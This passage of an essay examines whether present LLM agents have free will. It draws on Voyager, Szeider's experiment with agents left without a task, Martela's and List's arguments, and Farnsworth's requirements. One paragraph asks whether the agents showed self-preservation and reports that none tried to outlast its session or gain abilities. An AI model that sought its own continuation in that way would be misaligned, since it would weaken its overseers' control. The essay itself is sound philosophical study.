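3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, Voyager runs it in the game, and GPT-4 revises it if there are errors.
4. A separate request to GPT-4 checks whether the task has succeeded. If so, Voyager stores the program in a library for later use. After four failed rounds, it asks for another task.

Nobody gives Voyager a list of tasks, but the prompt in the second step gives it the overall aim of discovering and accomplishing as many different things as possible. The prompt also specifies that tasks should be new but not too hard for the character's current skills and materials. It excludes building and trading because GPT-4 receives only a text description and could not check the result.

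Voyager therefore resembles the autotelic agents that choose goals by a formula for learning progress, except that its designers wrote the criterion in English. If they had asked for tasks that kept the character safe and close to home, the same language model would presumably have proposed very different ones. The designers prompt GPT-4 for some reasoning and a single task, so its output need not include the tasks it rejects.

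### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed the overall aim from large language model (LLM) agents as far as possible. A simple loop restarted the model each time it finished and passed on its previous output, so the agent could continue without human prompts. The agent could store notes in memory and write to an operator, who replied only briefly. Szeider told the agent in its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and found three patterns.

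| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Set itself a project and carried it out | 7 | All runs of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | All runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 |

One of the o3 agents began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find routes by following scent trails. It then proposed a "negative pheromone" that would keep simulated ants away from bad routes, analysed the idea mathematically and designed an experiment. It wrote the program for the experiment and, with no means of running it, found four bugs by tracing through its steps. Its written plans clearly guided what it did in later cycles.

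A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it first read its stored description of itself. It then attributed this to a "strong internal pull" to consult that description before acting. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent's written prediction of its own actions can be wrong even one step ahead.

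The o3 agent thought about ants without being told to, but Szeider's prompt described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Telling an agent that it has no task is also an instruction, and an agent that did nothing for ten cycles would arguably have disobeyed the prompt.

The prompt can't explain why GPT-5 always started projects and Opus always philosophised, since both received the same one. Low randomness in the settings doesn't seem to explain their consistency either, because Grok 4 ran on the setting with the least randomness and was the only model to show all three patterns. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of the agents' behaviour. If so, their preferences come from within them in much the same sense as a person's temperament does.

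The agents also showed no sign of what Jaeger regards as an organism's basic goal, to go on existing. None tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more abilities or complained that its existence was interrupted between cycles. They had little opportunity to act on such a goal, since they could only take notes and send messages, but they could have asked to continue.

### Martela's case for free will in present agents

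The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that such agents already have free will. He applied List's three conditions to Voyager and to "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he finds that both have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. He thinks we need to assume this to understand how they work and predict what they will do. He also thinks the result applies broadly to present agents based on language models.

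According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela's condition of alternative possibilities requires an agent to have internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give it several real options, but doesn't require it to escape cause and effect. He calls the result "functional" free will. In Ethical Psychology's (2025) summary, he grants that these agents may lack "physical" free will, the ability to alter physical chains of causes.

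Voyager meets two of the conditions fairly easily. If it is gathering wood, its task of making a pickaxe explains why, and it would do something else if the task were changed to catching fish. The condition about options is harder to meet, because it depends on whether we really need to see Voyager as choosing. Voyager has a better case than the chess computer, because nobody can state a simple rule that predicts which task GPT-4 will propose for it. Spitenik is fictional, so it adds no evidence about actual machines.

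So far, research on the insides of networks has sometimes supported talk of options instead of making it unnecessary. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the Sokoban network from its weights, and their explanation itself refers to two routes and to how one eliminates the other. Ma and Rui, by contrast, found no internal evidence of a plan stored at the line break in most of the models they tested. Research can therefore partly settle whether an agent has options in a particular case, which gives some support to List's view that agency is a real feature of a system and not just a convenient way of describing it.

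### List's reservations and the problem of prompts

List is more cautious than Martela. He aims to say what free will in a machine would require, and leaves open whether any present system has it. One doubt is whether language models have beliefs at all. A model may contradict itself when the wording of a question changes, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" that merely string together statistically likely words.

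List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, accurate internal beliefs may help it do so, and whether it has them is therefore largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found that language models contain individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" that encode coordinates. The rhyme experiments suggest some caution. To show that such a neuron works as part of a belief, one would have to change it and see whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

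Another objection is that these systems act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should describe what they do as collaborations in which people initiate, supervise and manage the machine's actions, rather than as the machine acting on its own. List answers that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it is on standby the rest of the time. He compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He adds that some systems could stay active for very long periods. For example, a drone could watch a coastline for months and respond to threats nobody had defined in advance.

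Waiting for prompts is a weak reason to deny that an agent makes choices, since firefighters who respond only to calls still make choices at the fire. Removing the need for human prompts is also easy, as Szeider's loop shows, and it would be odd if a few lines of code that restart a model could give it free will.

But a prompt usually does more than activate the system. The delivery robot's owner might activate it and give it a goal in the same message, whereas a hibernating animal wakes with its own hunger. Nyholm's point is more convincing as a point about goals. That returns us to the question of how much of its goal an agent must supply itself, which a longer active period doesn't answer.

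### An assessment by Farnsworth's six requirements

The table at the end of this section applies Farnsworth's requirements to a common kind of present AI agent, a trained language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a developer's instructions. Two of the requirements need explanation first.

To assess R1, we have to know what the agent is. Many agents can use the same language model at once, and one agent can change models. After the tenth cycle, Szeider had each of the six models continue each of the 18 histories and report how much the agent experienced, on a scale from 1 (nothing) to 10 (as much as a human being). The same history could receive ratings as low as 1 and as high as 9. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. These reports are therefore poor evidence of experience, which Tononi and colleagues require for free will.

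They also make it hard to say who was reporting. If the agent is the model, a new agent was describing another agent's past. If the agent is the history and the memory, the same agent was reporting throughout, but its opinion of itself changed each time. The agent may be best understood as the combination of model, history and memory, as List's view suggests, so that replacing the model produces a new agent with the old one's memories.

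For R2, the "temperature" setting matters, because it controls how random the choice of each token is. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option *i*, the probability of selecting it at temperature *T* is:

*P*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose a language model controlling the delivery robot has only two options, and gives "charge" a probability of 0.7 and "deliver" a probability of 0.3. The robot charges 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5, and 99% at 0.2. At 0, the program always takes the more likely option.

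At a sampling temperature above 0, both options have a non-zero probability given the exact state of the network, though this randomness counts against R3. The randomness usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, in which case the states of the network and the generator together determine the result.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1: there is a self to do the determining | Disputed | The agent does not build or maintain itself, so Farnsworth would deny that it has a self. List could accept the system that the computer implements. |
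| R2: more than one option has a non-zero probability of being enacted | Disputed | Several options qualify if we leave out the state of the random generator. Only one does if we include it, or if the temperature is 0. |
| R3: there is an internal means of choosing that is not merely random | Met | The network's own processing sets the probabilities, and altering what it represents can change the output in a predictable way. At low temperatures, chance has little influence. |
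| R4: the options come from an internal model of the self, which can calculate the future that would follow from each | Partly met | The agent can write down several options with their likely results. Inside language models, researchers have found planned words and some rivals to them, but little sign of predicted consequences for the options a model rejects. |
| R5: the choice evaluates the options by an internally generated goal | Partly met | The agent can set its own tasks and work out the steps. Its instructions and training supply the standard by which it does so. Farnsworth would call this unmet, because he also requires organisational closure. |
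| R6: there are at least two nested levels of choice and goal | Met | Voyager chooses tasks by its overall aim and actions by the task. It cannot exchange the overall aim for another, but R6 asks only for two levels. |
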